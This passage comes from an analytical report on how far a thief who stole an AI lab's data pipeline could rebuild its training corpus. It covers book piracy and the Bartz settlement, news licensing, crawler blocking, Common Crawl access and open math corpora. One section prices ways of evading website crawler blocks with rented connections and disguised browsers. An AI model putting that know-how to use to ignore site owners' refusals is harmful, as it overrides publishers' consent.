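| Purchased crawls | Probably, from the same vendor | Partly, from Common Crawl |
| Licensed news and reviews | If the publisher agrees | Partly, by scraping the sites |
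| Books | Yes, in print | Yes, by scanning or from pirate sites |
| Video transcripts | Sometimes | Yes, with the videos and speech recognition |
| Private code | Rarely | No |
| User conversations | Small amounts, from resellers | Only with a popular product |
| Expert-written material | Sometimes | Yes, by hiring experts |

### Crawls, code and conversations

Reflection does not name the third-party providers that supplied some of Beam's web pages. A thief who knew their names might do better to become a customer, perhaps through a front company, because stealing Beam's raw pages would be slow. The pool of web text that Li and colleagues assembled for DCLM has 200 billion documents and takes up 370 terabytes after compression. At that rate, the text of Beam's 245 billion raw pages would take up about 450 terabytes, and the original HTML would take up more. Copying 450 terabytes over a one-gigabit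 connection would take six weeks.

A lab's own old crawls are harder to replace, because a new crawler can't visit pages that have gone offline or sites that now block AI companies.

Most of Beam's code would be fairly easy to collect again. For its software engineering data, Reflection used GitHub repositories with their issues, commit histories and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). It removed files with restrictive licenses from its pretraining code, so a thief who ignored licenses would have more code to choose from than Reflection did. A company's internal code would be harder to collect again because public crawlers haven't collected it. The lab's own code may be the most exposed, since an intruder who reaches the pipeline's repository might also be able to copy neighboring ones.

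Only companies with popular assistants collect many user conversations. A thief could buy some from the resellers who supply distillers, but these conversations might not be typical of what the lab's customers ask. Video transcripts are easier to recreate because speech recognition software is free, although the thief would still need access to the videos. Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of AI licensing deals, doubts that labs will run out of new material. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he argues that people record more of the world every year, from phone videos to the cameras at Madison Square Garden.

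Licensed textbooks, such as those behind some of Beam's midtraining data, are a limited barrier to a thief. The license gives Reflection permission to use the books, but a thief willing to ignore licensing needs only a copy of each one.

### Anthropic's library

Anthropic's book collection is unusually well documented because authors sued the company over it in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California traces its history. In early 2021, an Anthropic cofounder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company then downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen) in June 2021 and at least two million from another pirate site, the Pirate Library Mirror, in July 2022. Many were duplicates, and *The Herd*, one of the plaintiffs' novels, appeared five times.

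In February 2024, Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent a few emails to publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. His team then spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

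A thief could do all of this too, but it would take time and a lot of warehouse space, so stealing the finished text would be much more convenient. If a book averages 100,000 words, or about 130,000 tokens, a million books contain 130 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the unique tokens in Beam's corpus. At FineWeb's ratio of size to tokens, they would take up about 0.4 terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection could transfer in under an hour. The scanned page images would be far larger, but a thief who wanted training text wouldn't need them.

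### News deals and what they pay for

Several news deals have known prices or terms. Kelly's list covers some, and Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, reports others:

| Deal | Reported terms | Source |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | $250 million over five years | The Media Copilot |
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year | Tobitt |
| *The New York Times* and Google | $100 million | The Media Copilot |
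| Reach and Amazon | Payment by usage, for the Nova model and Alexa | Tobitt |

News Corp has sold its content to two rival AI companies at a similar annual price, so at least some publishers will sell to more than one lab. An ordinary competitor could probably buy the same text. A company under sanctions, or one that publishers distrust, would have more trouble doing so.

These sums would be very high for training text alone. A publisher's archive of 10 million articles averaging 1,000 tokens each would contain 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1 percent of Beam's unique tokens. A small open model could write a hundred times as many tokens for about $75,000. Buyers must also be paying for other things, such as accurate reporting, new stories every day, the right to show them to users and a lower risk of being sued.

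The market is also moving away from training. According to Kelly, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but only 40 to 50 percent now emphasize it. More of the money goes to retrieval, in which a finished model looks up articles while answering a question. Yahoo recently became the first buyer of a collective license for this use. Payments depend on how much of a publisher's content the AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

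Other recent deals fit this pattern. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI includes a button that lets users request a quote from a business. Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* reports that Apple has offered partnerships to more than 20 news organizations, whose journalism would reach users through its assistant, Siri AI. In November, Anthropic paid a news publisher for the first time, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*. The deal, with the Associated Press, let Claude show live results on the night of the US midterm elections, according to IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), a Chinese summary of an *Adweek* report.

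Some licensing deals could cover training, retrieval or both, such as the multi-year license Condé Nast has signed with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*).

A stolen pretraining corpus would not include text that the lab retrieves but does not train on. A single theft also couldn't supply a live news feed. A thief would need continuing access to the lab's systems to get new articles, though much of the same news would be available on the publishers' websites.

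### What the court cases changed

The *Bartz* ruling of June 2025 distinguished between using books and acquiring them. The court held that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, so Anthropic did not need their permission. Scanning books that it had bought was also fair use, because the scans only replaced the paper copies. But Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies.

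Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). It covers 482,460 works and pays about $3,000 for each before costs and fees, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. The number of works is much smaller than the seven million pirated copies, partly because the settlement excludes duplicates and books without a timely US copyright registration. The authors gave up claims over past copying for training but can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward, so the settlement does not license future models.

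In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week as *Bartz*, another judge of the same court also ruled for the AI company. That judge was more lenient about pirated sources and treated Meta's downloads as fair because their ultimate purpose was training. But *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) notes the judge's warning that authors with better evidence of market harm could win other cases.

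In the first appellate ruling on AI training, on September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a decision that the AI company Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters's copyright by training on its headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court for deciding that headnotes qualify for copyright at all. Ross had used the material to build a direct competitor, and the court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. The result may therefore have little bearing on general chatbots, but it is a warning to anyone training a specialized product on a rival's text.

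These cases make buying and scanning books look cheap compared with pirating them. A used paperback costs a few dollars, while Anthropic is paying about $3,000 for each pirated work on the list. But the cases would do little to deter a thief outside the reach of American courts, and a foreign lab willing to steal a pipeline would presumably also be willing to use LibGen.

### How much books and documents seem to help

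Court records suggest that labs value books highly. Anthropic compared the effects of using more, fewer and different books, and became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. According to the court, it came to value well-written books most. It wanted "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of".

This is useful evidence of what Anthropic believed, but it can't be used to estimate gains in benchmark scores or compute efficiency. Both sides also had reasons to emphasize the books' usefulness. The authors wanted to show that their work had value, and Anthropic argued that copying it was reasonably necessary for training. The court added that Anthropic could have done without books by spending more on staff writers, engineers to improve bad examples, and electricity for additional training, so the books may mostly have saved money.

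Meta seems to have reached a similar conclusion. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* said that Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 solely to test whether its books made good training data. The US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that Meta tried to license books from publishers, gave up because this was harder than it had expected, and trained several versions of its Llama model on books from pirate libraries. Meta probably wouldn't have taken that legal risk if its first test had gone badly.

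Reflection reports, without giving figures, that adding more high-quality PDF documents to its training data in controlled experiments showed no clear sign of diminishing returns within the range it tested. This suggests that a lab with a larger library would still benefit from the extra text. It doesn't show that the library has to be private, since many PDFs are freely available online.

### When adding good sources made a corpus worse

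DCLM provides a more precise test, and its result is less favorable to curated sources. Li and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on four web corpora. They then trained new models on mixtures of 67 percent web text and 33 percent text from other sources: Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, GitHub code and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The changes in score were:

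| Web corpus | CORE, web text only | CORE with other sources | Change in CORE | Change over all 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| RedPajama (web part) | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

The extra sources helped the three weaker corpora and hurt the best one. Filtering also mattered much more than mixing. Even with the extra sources, C4 scored 5.2 points lower than DCLM-Baseline did without them.

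The results probably differ because the extra sources displaced pages of different quality. In C4, they replaced a third of a fairly mediocre set of pages, while in DCLM-Baseline they replaced pages chosen by a classifier that Li and colleagues had picked because it raised CORE scores. Some of the difference could also be chance, since DataDecide found variation of a similar size between random seeds, although on different tests.

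The experiment suggests that a thief with a good filter for public web pages could make up for the lack of Wikipedia and books on general knowledge and language tasks. But it doesn't cover most of the reasons frontier labs buy data.

A frontier lab can run short of good web pages. The test models trained on 28.8 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion, so every book replaced high-quality web text that the model had not yet seen. Beam's training used 8.33 trillion tokens of English web text alone, more than twice what DCLM-Baseline contains. In a run that long, a new book might instead replace the second or third repeat of a web page, so it would be more likely to help.

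CORE mostly measures language understanding, so GitHub code could do little to raise the score. Li and colleagues found that extra sources hurt results on CORE, but they acknowledge that models trained on DCLM-Baseline are weaker at code and mathematics. To make their largest model more broadly useful, they added both to its training data, with mathematics supplying 30 percent of the text near the end of training.

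Averages can also hide gains in rare knowledge. Suppose a set of licensed medical textbooks raised the score on one of CORE's 22 tasks by 10 points and changed nothing else. The average would rise by less than half a point, which a lab could easily mistake for noise. A model with 1.4 billion parameters may also be too small to retain much from specialized books, while a model the size of Beam could retain more.

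The experiment can't measure the value of recent information, because DCLM's web pages all date from before 2023 and its tests don't depend on current events. The added sources were public collections, so the result doesn't directly apply to purchased crawls or licensed textbooks.

To judge a new source for midtraining, Reflection trains a small model on half new data and half data from the mixture used in its last large run. It then looks for changes in particular skills, including unwanted changes. A lab could use a similar test to decide whether to renew a $50 million license, but a source might have a much weaker effect when it supplies 1 percent of the data in a large run than when it supplies half the data in a small test.

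### What the code would still reveal

Stolen code doesn't contain the licensed, private or purchased text, but a thief could probably learn from it where the lab got that text. A pipeline has to find each source in storage, read its format and assign it a mixture weight, so its settings are likely to include the names of datasets and vendors. Beam's frozen training file links every stretch of text to its source document, so a thief who copied it would have both the text and a record of its origins.

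A thief who learned the vendors' names could immediately try to buy the same crawl, or to steal it from the vendor if the vendor's security was weaker than the lab's. Mixture weights would help the thief decide what to get first, since a source that a lab repeats four times is probably worth more per token than one it mostly leaves out. But a lab may also repeat a source because it has too little of that kind of text, so the weights would be an imperfect guide.

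A list of the books a lab chose for training could save a thief most of the work of assembling a book dataset, because the thief could buy or download those books and ignore the rest. Anthropic cataloged the print books it bought, and the two data mixtures the court describes each used only a fraction of them. A list of a million ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books, takes up about 14 megabytes.

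Test results for each source would be worth even more. A thief could learn from them which expensive datasets had made no difference, and which skills had improved when the lab added a particular publisher or subject. A thief could also use a source list for extortion if it showed that the lab had trained on pirated or improperly obtained text.

Anthropic evidently considers the composition of its training data sensitive. During the *Bartz* case, it gave the plaintiffs a spreadsheet showing what was in various data mixtures, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over the spreadsheet when the court ruled in June.

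## How much of the open web can still be crawled

A thief who copies a pipeline without its corpus still needs web pages to run through it. The thief could get old pages from Common Crawl's archive, but would have to wait for the next public snapshot or run a crawler to get new ones. Many websites now try to keep out both Common Crawl's crawler and any the thief might run.

### How sites refuse crawlers

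| Method | How it works | What happens if a crawler ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A text file on the site lists which crawlers may visit which pages | The crawler gets the page |
| Terms of service | The owner sets conditions for using the site | The crawler gets the page, but the owner may sue |
| Network-level blocking | The server refuses requests from known or suspicious crawlers | The crawler gets nothing unless it can disguise itself |
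| Payment demand | The server answers with a price | The crawler gets nothing until it pays, if a network block backs up the demand |
| Login | The server sends the page only to account holders | The crawler gets nothing without an account |

The first two methods rely on crawlers to comply voluntarily. Rules in robots.txt apply to crawlers by name, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot or Common Crawl's CCBot, but each crawler reports its own name, so a dishonest one can give a false name. *terms.txt* (2026) argues that website owners are using this simple signal of preference in place of a licensing system. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, reports that some publishers are trying to strengthen their terms by adding contracts that allow crawling only for search, and plan to bill AI companies for anything else and sue those that don't pay.

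Network-level blocking has become much easier for small sites because companies such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, offer it as a service. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also began testing "pay per crawl", which responds to a crawler's page request with a price and lets the crawler repeat the request if it agrees to pay. Because Cloudflare sells these products, it has an interest in making unwanted crawling look serious. Independent counts are a better guide to how much of the web has closed.

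### Counting the refusals

The best-known early count is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), in which Longpre and colleagues examined the websites behind several open corpora. According to *terms.txt*, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers were almost nonexistent in April 2023. A year later, these restrictions covered more than 5 percent of the tokens in those corpora and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites.

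*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked the million most visited websites in September 2025. Of these, 10.6 percent fully blocked GPTBot, 9.5 percent fully blocked CCBot and 9.1 percent fully blocked ClaudeBot, while 4 percent blocked Google's search crawler. Popular sites were much more likely to block GPTBot, and a quarter of the top thousand did.

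Small companies seem to care less about being crawled. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that only 18 percent of 569 startup websites had a robots.txt file naming any of 14 AI crawlers. Even that figure overstates refusals, because a site can name a crawler to let it in.

Whether a site blocks a lab's own crawler or Common Crawl's matters for a thief. If a site blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but not Common Crawl's CCBot, its pages still end up in the public archive, where anyone, including OpenAI, can download them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers admitted OpenAI's crawlers because of licensing agreements, while refusing other popular AI crawlers. Stealing OpenAI's code would not give a thief permission to crawl those newspapers.

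All these counts probably understate how much of the web is closed to crawlers, because a site can block them at the network level without listing the block in robots.txt. Seven of the startup sites refused the researchers' request for that file, perhaps because of a firewall, and the study had to count them as open.

The sites that block crawlers are also better than average. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55 percent of the news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated high in factual accuracy blocked GPTBot, compared with 4 percent of those it rated low. Between FineWeb's first release of 2020 and one from 2025, the share of tokens from highly accurate outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent. News is a tiny part of the corpus in both releases, so the decline would hardly affect a model's general ability, but it could make the model less reliable on recent events.

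### Common Crawl in late 2026

Common Crawl still publishes a snapshot every month. The one for October 2026 has 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. Figures from Vaughan (2025), in *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*, and Common Crawl's *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) show how the snapshots have changed over a year:

| | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 2.42 billion | 2.14 billion | −12% |
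| Hosts (roughly, websites) | 47.6 million | 40.5 million | −15% |
| Addresses not visited before | 763 million | 603 million | −21% |

Common Crawl has not explained the decline, and blocking may not be the cause. The size of a snapshot depends mostly on how many pages Common Crawl decides to visit. Common Crawl (2025) has a list of over a trillion known pages, so each snapshot covers about 0.2 percent of them, and when a page is blocked, the crawler has plenty of others to try. The decline has also leveled off, with every snapshot since April 2026 containing between 2.10 and 2.19 billion pages.

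Publishers are a bigger threat to Common Crawl's archive. In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that the archive held millions of paywalled articles. PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl the AI training data backdoor* explains that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, never runs the code that a browser uses to check for a subscription. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) denies that the crawler goes behind paywalls. Both accounts can be true if a site sends the whole article to every visitor and relies on the browser to hide it.

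In June 2026, Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop collecting the group's members' protected content and remove what it already had (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Common Crawl also keeps a public registry of opt-out requests, in which one entry from another trade group, the News/Media Alliance, covers more than 900 news sites.

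A thief may still be able to get pages that have been removed from Common Crawl, which says it cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools and indexes. Someone who uses the index to fetch selected pages would therefore miss a removed article, but someone who downloads whole files would still get it. Even if a court ordered Common Crawl to delete the originals, copies of much of the text would survive in FineWeb, DCLM's pool and private collections.

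### Has access to the archive been restricted?

One recent paper, *MoganBert-TR* (Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay, 2026), suggests that Common Crawl has become harder to use. It describes collecting Turkish pages for a small language model and reports that unauthenticated access to them is "restricted at the index level" and that in practice the data can be downloaded only through S3, Amazon's storage service.

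Anyone can download Common Crawl's data over an ordinary web connection without an Amazon account (Common Crawl, *Get Started*). Common Crawl ended anonymous access through S3 in April 2022 but kept the same data open over the web (Common Crawl, 2022). In May 2026, it began letting web pages read the archive and its main index directly from a visitor's browser (Common Crawl, 2026). A separate index server, meant for looking up single addresses, has strict rate limits.

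Yılmaz and colleagues may have run into those limits or tried to use S3 without an account. *Get Started* has contained contradictory instructions, with one passage requiring authentication for S3 and another giving a command for anonymous use. Either way, the restriction applies to certain access routes, not to Turkish pages or the index as a whole. Since April, Common Crawl has also provided snapshots through Hugging Face.

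Size is a more practical obstacle. The July 2026 snapshot's HTML is about 93 terabytes compressed and would take 8.6 days to download over a one-gigabit connection. A hundred snapshots of that size would take more than two years. A thief who wanted the whole archive would need a much faster connection, or computers in the Amazon data centers in Virginia where it is stored. Using those computers requires an Amazon account, which a company under sanctions could have trouble getting.

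### What old snapshots can and cannot supply

Old snapshots already contain most of what new restrictions would keep from a thief. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20 percent of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their domains now block Common Crawl from crawling. A corpus built entirely from new crawls would lack those pages, but the old copies remain available.

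A rough calculation shows that an archive like this goes out of date slowly. At July's rate, Common Crawl finds about 7.2 billion new addresses a year. About half of the top million sites are in English, and if the same share of new addresses lead to English pages, that makes 3.6 billion. *CuraWeb* reports 41.4 billion distinct English documents in twelve years of snapshots, so a thief who missed a whole year of new pages would lack the equivalent of about 9 percent of that total. The real loss of text would be smaller, because many new addresses lead to copies of old pages.

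The loss would mostly be of recent knowledge, though. A model trained on snapshots that end in 2024 could explain photosynthesis but not a programming library released in 2026. Retrieval could supply some of the missing information when the model answers a question, as long as the relevant sites don't block the thief's software.

Common Crawl also misses text for technical reasons unrelated to permission. Before March 2025, it cut off every file after 1 mebibyte (about a million bytes), and the limit is now 5. This probably damages long PDFs most, and a thief with Reflection's PDF system could not restore the missing pages. CCBot also doesn't run browser code, so it must miss text on sites that use such code to load their articles. A lab with enough computing power can open those pages in a full browser and save what appears.

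### Pages written by language models

Newer snapshots contain more text generated by language models, which have made it very cheap to fill a website with fluent articles. Filters from 2024 were not designed to recognize this text. Rules about punctuation and repetition catch clumsy spam, but a competent model's output passes them because it uses complete sentences, and deduplication misses reworded copies.

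Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results offer some indirect evidence on whether this has lowered quality. They used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to score 10,000 passages from each FineWeb release since 2015. The share of tokens that passed its threshold rose from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since.

That could mean that the web has become slightly more educational, or that the classifier gives machine-written text higher scores. The second explanation is plausible, since Wikipedia-style rewriting raised the same classifier's scores in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's tests. Either way, the scores don't measure how much of the new text is machine-written or whether its facts are right.

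Machine-written pages aren't necessarily bad for training, since labs deliberately rephrase web pages to make training data. But a lab chooses the sources and prompts and can check the results, while a thief who crawls the web has no control over how the machine-written pages were made. A stolen filter that a lab had updated to deal with these pages could therefore be more useful on a 2026 snapshot than on one from 2019, which contains hardly any of them.

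### What it costs to ignore a refusal

All these counts matter only if a crawler obeys robots.txt, which is voluntary, and someone who steals code will not obey it. A thief could reach pages that the lab it stole from had agreed not to crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite studies from 2025 in which crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) describes other research that found only moderate compliance among AI crawlers, partly because some used false names.

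Network-level blocks cost more to get around. The thief would have to spread its requests over many internet addresses, usually by renting access to other people's connections, and make each one look like it came from an ordinary browser. A page in the July snapshot averages about 44 kilobytes after compression. At an assumed price of $2 per gigabyte for rented connections, a billion such pages would cost about $87,000. If the thief had to load pages in a full browser, with their scripts and images, each might take 2 megabytes, which would raise the bill to $4 million.

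Crawling the whole web this way would be expensive, but the most valuable sites are a small part of it. Suppose that 900 news sites have 100,000 articles each. Even at 2 megabytes per page, collecting all 90 million articles would cost $360,000, much less than a large training run. Blocking therefore does more to stop a thief from copying the web in bulk than from copying a short list of good sites. The thief could get that list from stolen mixture weights or test results.

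Evasion also carries risks besides the expense. Some site owners use programs such as Iocaine to feed nonsense to unwanted crawlers, and the thief's filters would have to catch it. Pages that a server sends only to subscribers require an account, which the site owner can close if it downloads thousands of articles. A company with customers or assets in the United States could also be sued.

A thief might also pay someone else to do the crawling. In November 2026, *The New York Times* and three other newspapers sued Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, accusing it of bypassing paywalls and selling scraped articles to AI companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*). If the accusation is true, Brave's customers were getting closed pages without having to bypass any restrictions themselves.

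### Whether closure makes stolen code more valuable

Closing the web to crawlers affects a thief and an honest developer in much the same way if both rely on public crawls. Teams A and B from the beginning of this report lose the same pages, so the stolen recipe should keep most of its advantage over the best public one. That advantage may even grow, because getting more good text out of a fixed archive matters more when there is little new text to add.

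*CuraWeb* shows how much there is to gain from old pages. Removing exact copies and blacklisted sites left 39.1 billion documents. Traditional filtering rules would have kept 12.7 billion of them, while CuraWeb's gentler rules kept 34.2 billion. Later steps reduced this to a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, all from snapshots no newer than 2024. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on this corpus beat those trained on strong public corpora, including FineWeb-Edu and DCLM's, by an average of 1.8 percent. The method is public, so it raises the baseline for everyone, but a lab's secret improvements would work on these old snapshots too.

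The gap between B and C, the lab itself, is likely to grow. The lab has its own past crawls, its licenses and the money to keep fetching new pages, while each year of restrictions increases the amount of text that a thief can't get from public snapshots. The restrictions probably make the code slightly more valuable compared with public methods, but a poorer substitute for the lab's whole operation. For a thief who wants to match the lab on recent knowledge, the stored crawls become a better target than the code, even though they are much harder to copy unnoticed.

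## Rebuilding math and code corpora from published recipes

In February 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it extracted 120 billion tokens of mathematics from Common Crawl, but it did not release the text. At least four other teams have since built math corpora from the same public archive. Their work is the closest available equivalent to an experiment in which a team has a lab's recipe but not its data.

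### DeepSeek's mining loop

Mathematics makes up less than 1 percent of Common Crawl, so most of the work is in finding it. DeepSeek started with 40 billion pages after deduplication and kept 35.5 million, about one in 1,100. A classifier that wrongly accepted 1 percent of non-mathematical pages would let in about 400 million, eleven times as many as the finished corpus contains.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, describe a loop that improves the classifier a little each time:

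1. Seed. Take 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath, an open corpus from 2023, as good examples, and 500,000 other Common Crawl pages as bad ones.
2. Classifier. Train fastText to tell them apart.
3. Recall. Score all 40 billion pages and keep the top of the ranking. To decide how much to keep, the team trained models on the top 40, 80, 120 and 160 billion tokens. In the first round it kept 40 billion.
4. Domain discovery. Group the pages by website. If the classifier has collected more than 10 percent of a site's pages, treat the site as mathematical.
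5. Human annotation. Have people mark which parts of those sites contain mathematics, such as the questions section of the forum MathOverflow. Add the pages there that the classifier missed to the seed.
6. Repeat with the larger seed.

A classifier trained on one corpus mostly finds more pages like those in that corpus. Steps 4 and 5 address this by also using each page's location, which let the team find mathematical pages that did not look like OpenWebMath and train the classifier to recognize them. The team stopped at the fourth round because nearly 98 percent of the pages had already been collected in the third.

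To test the result, Shao and colleagues trained copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on different math corpora for 150 billion tokens each. The model trained on DeepSeek's corpus scored 23.8 percent on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, compared with 11.5 percent for the one trained on OpenWebMath. They also reported that training on MathPile, a corpus made up mostly of papers from the preprint server arXiv, did not improve the GSM8K score (2.7 percent, against 2.9 with no math training), so rivals could rule out an obvious source.

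### Four attempts to match it

OpenWebMath itself is small. Its makers filtered more than 200 billion HTML files down to 6.3 million documents, according to *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model. The four later corpora each changed a different part of the method:

- InfiMM-WebMath follows DeepSeek most closely. Han, Jian and colleagues (2024), in *InfiMM-WebMath-40B*, used the same kind of seed but had no human annotators. They asked Llama 3 70B to grade about a million pages, then trained a second classifier on the ones it rated highly. Their funnel went from 57.2 billion Chinese and English pages to 24 million.
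- FineMath automated the search for websites. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, accepted any site on which a classifier had found at least ten good pages, and added sites from the two earlier corpora. They then graded the pages again with a prompt that favored step-by-step reasoning at school level.
- MegaMath went for size and for intact equations. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaMath*, processed 99 snapshots and rewrote the equations in each page's HTML before extracting the text. With code and synthetic text, the whole collection has 371 billion tokens.
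- Nemotron-CC-Math skipped the search. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, took the page addresses from all four open corpora above, fetched the original HTML of 230 million pages and extracted the text again with better tools.

Three teams have trained otherwise identical models on several of these corpora. Where the table gives two scores, the first is for GSM8K and the second is for MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores are comparable only within a column.

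| Corpus | Paper | Tokens (billions) | DeepSeek, 1.3B model | Hugging Face, 1.7B model (GSM8K only) | Nvidia, 8B model, 100B tokens | Nvidia, 8B model, 300B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 2023 | 14.7 | 11.5 / 8.9 | 10 | 71.4 / 29.2 | 76.4 / 34.2 |
| DeepSeekMath (private) | Feb 2024 | 120 | 23.8 / 13.6 | – | – | – |
| InfiMM-WebMath | Sep 2024 | 40 | – | 14 | – | – |
| FineMath-4+ | Feb 2025 | 9.6 | – | about 28 | 76.0 / 35.8 | – |
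| FineMath-3+ | Feb 2025 | 34 | – | – | – | 79.5 / 34.6 |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro | Apr 2025 | 15.1 | – | – | 73.5 / 34.0 | – |
| MegaMath-Web | Apr 2025 | 264 | – | – | – | 78.2 / 31.6 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ | Aug 2025 | 52 | – | – | 76.3 / 40.6 | – |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | Aug 2025 | 133 | – | – | – | 80.1 / 44.2 |

### How long it took to catch up

Judging by published scores, a public corpus caught up with DeepSeek's in seven months. Han and colleagues at ByteDance reported a GSM8K score of 26.1 for InfiMM-WebMath and 23.8 for DeepSeek's corpus. However, their scores for DeepSeek's corpus on GSM8K and another test are identical to those DeepSeek had published, so they seem to have copied both from DeepSeek's paper. DeepSeek had started from a different model, which scored 2.9 before any math training, while Han and colleagues started from a coding model that already scored 4.8.

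Nobody outside DeepSeek can fairly test its corpus against public ones, so the best available comparison uses OpenWebMath as a shared baseline. Training on DeepSeek's corpus gave roughly twice the GSM8K score of training on OpenWebMath, and FineMath's strictest version gave nearly three times the OpenWebMath score in Hugging Face's test. Comparing ratios from two different models is crude, but it suggests that a public corpus matched the quality of DeepSeek's within about a year.

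Matching both the size and quality of DeepSeek's corpus took longer. MegaMath-Web, released 14 months after DeepSeek's paper, was more than twice as large, but in Nvidia's longer test a model trained on it scored lower on MATH than one trained on the much smaller OpenWebMath. Nemotron-CC-Math, released 18 months after the paper, had 133 billion tokens and produced the best scores in both of Nvidia's tests.

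By then, Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5-Math on a larger corpus, which Zhou and colleagues put at a trillion tokens. Alibaba hasn't released that corpus either. Public corpora had therefore caught up with the lab that published its method, but not necessarily with the best lab.

Open math data has kept improving. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes training on a second version of Nemotron-CC-Math and on a newer corpus, UltraData-Math. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) adds refined versions of Nvidia's data. Companies also compare their private math data with the public sets, as *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes for the Ling 2.0 models and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes for a Russian model. Old recipes are still in use, and *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes following Hugging Face's from early 2025 for part of its math data.

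### Choosing pages and keeping equations

Web pages store equations in many ways, including LaTeX (the typesetting language mathematicians use), MathML (markup for browsers), scripts and images. General text extractors often drop the equations. Han and colleagues show that one such extractor, trafilatura, keeps the words "Gauss's law may be expressed as:" from a Wikipedia article on Gauss's law but loses the formula that should follow. The remaining prose is fluent, so a quality classifier could easily pass it.

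Zhou and colleagues measured the damage directly. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on math pages from one snapshot and averaged five benchmarks:

- Before the extra training, the model scored 11.2.
- With text from ordinary trafilatura, it scored 22.0.
- With the equations converted to LaTeX first, and then trafilatura, it scored 23.8.

Surprisingly, most of the benefit remained without the equations. A small model may be able to learn most of what fairly easy test problems require from the words and plain numbers.

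The effect looks larger in Nvidia's experiment. Lynx, a text-only browser, renders each page with its equations and code in place. Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, then removes menus and converts every equation to LaTeX. Nvidia took the page addresses from earlier corpora and the quality classifier from FineMath, so the extraction and cleaning were most of what was new. A model trained on the resulting corpus scored 9.6 points higher on MATH than one trained on FineMath-3+. Repetition is unlikely to explain much of that gap, because the test repeated FineMath-3+ only about 2.6 times. But Nvidia did not test Lynx without the clean-up, so the effects of Lynx and the clean-up can't be separated.

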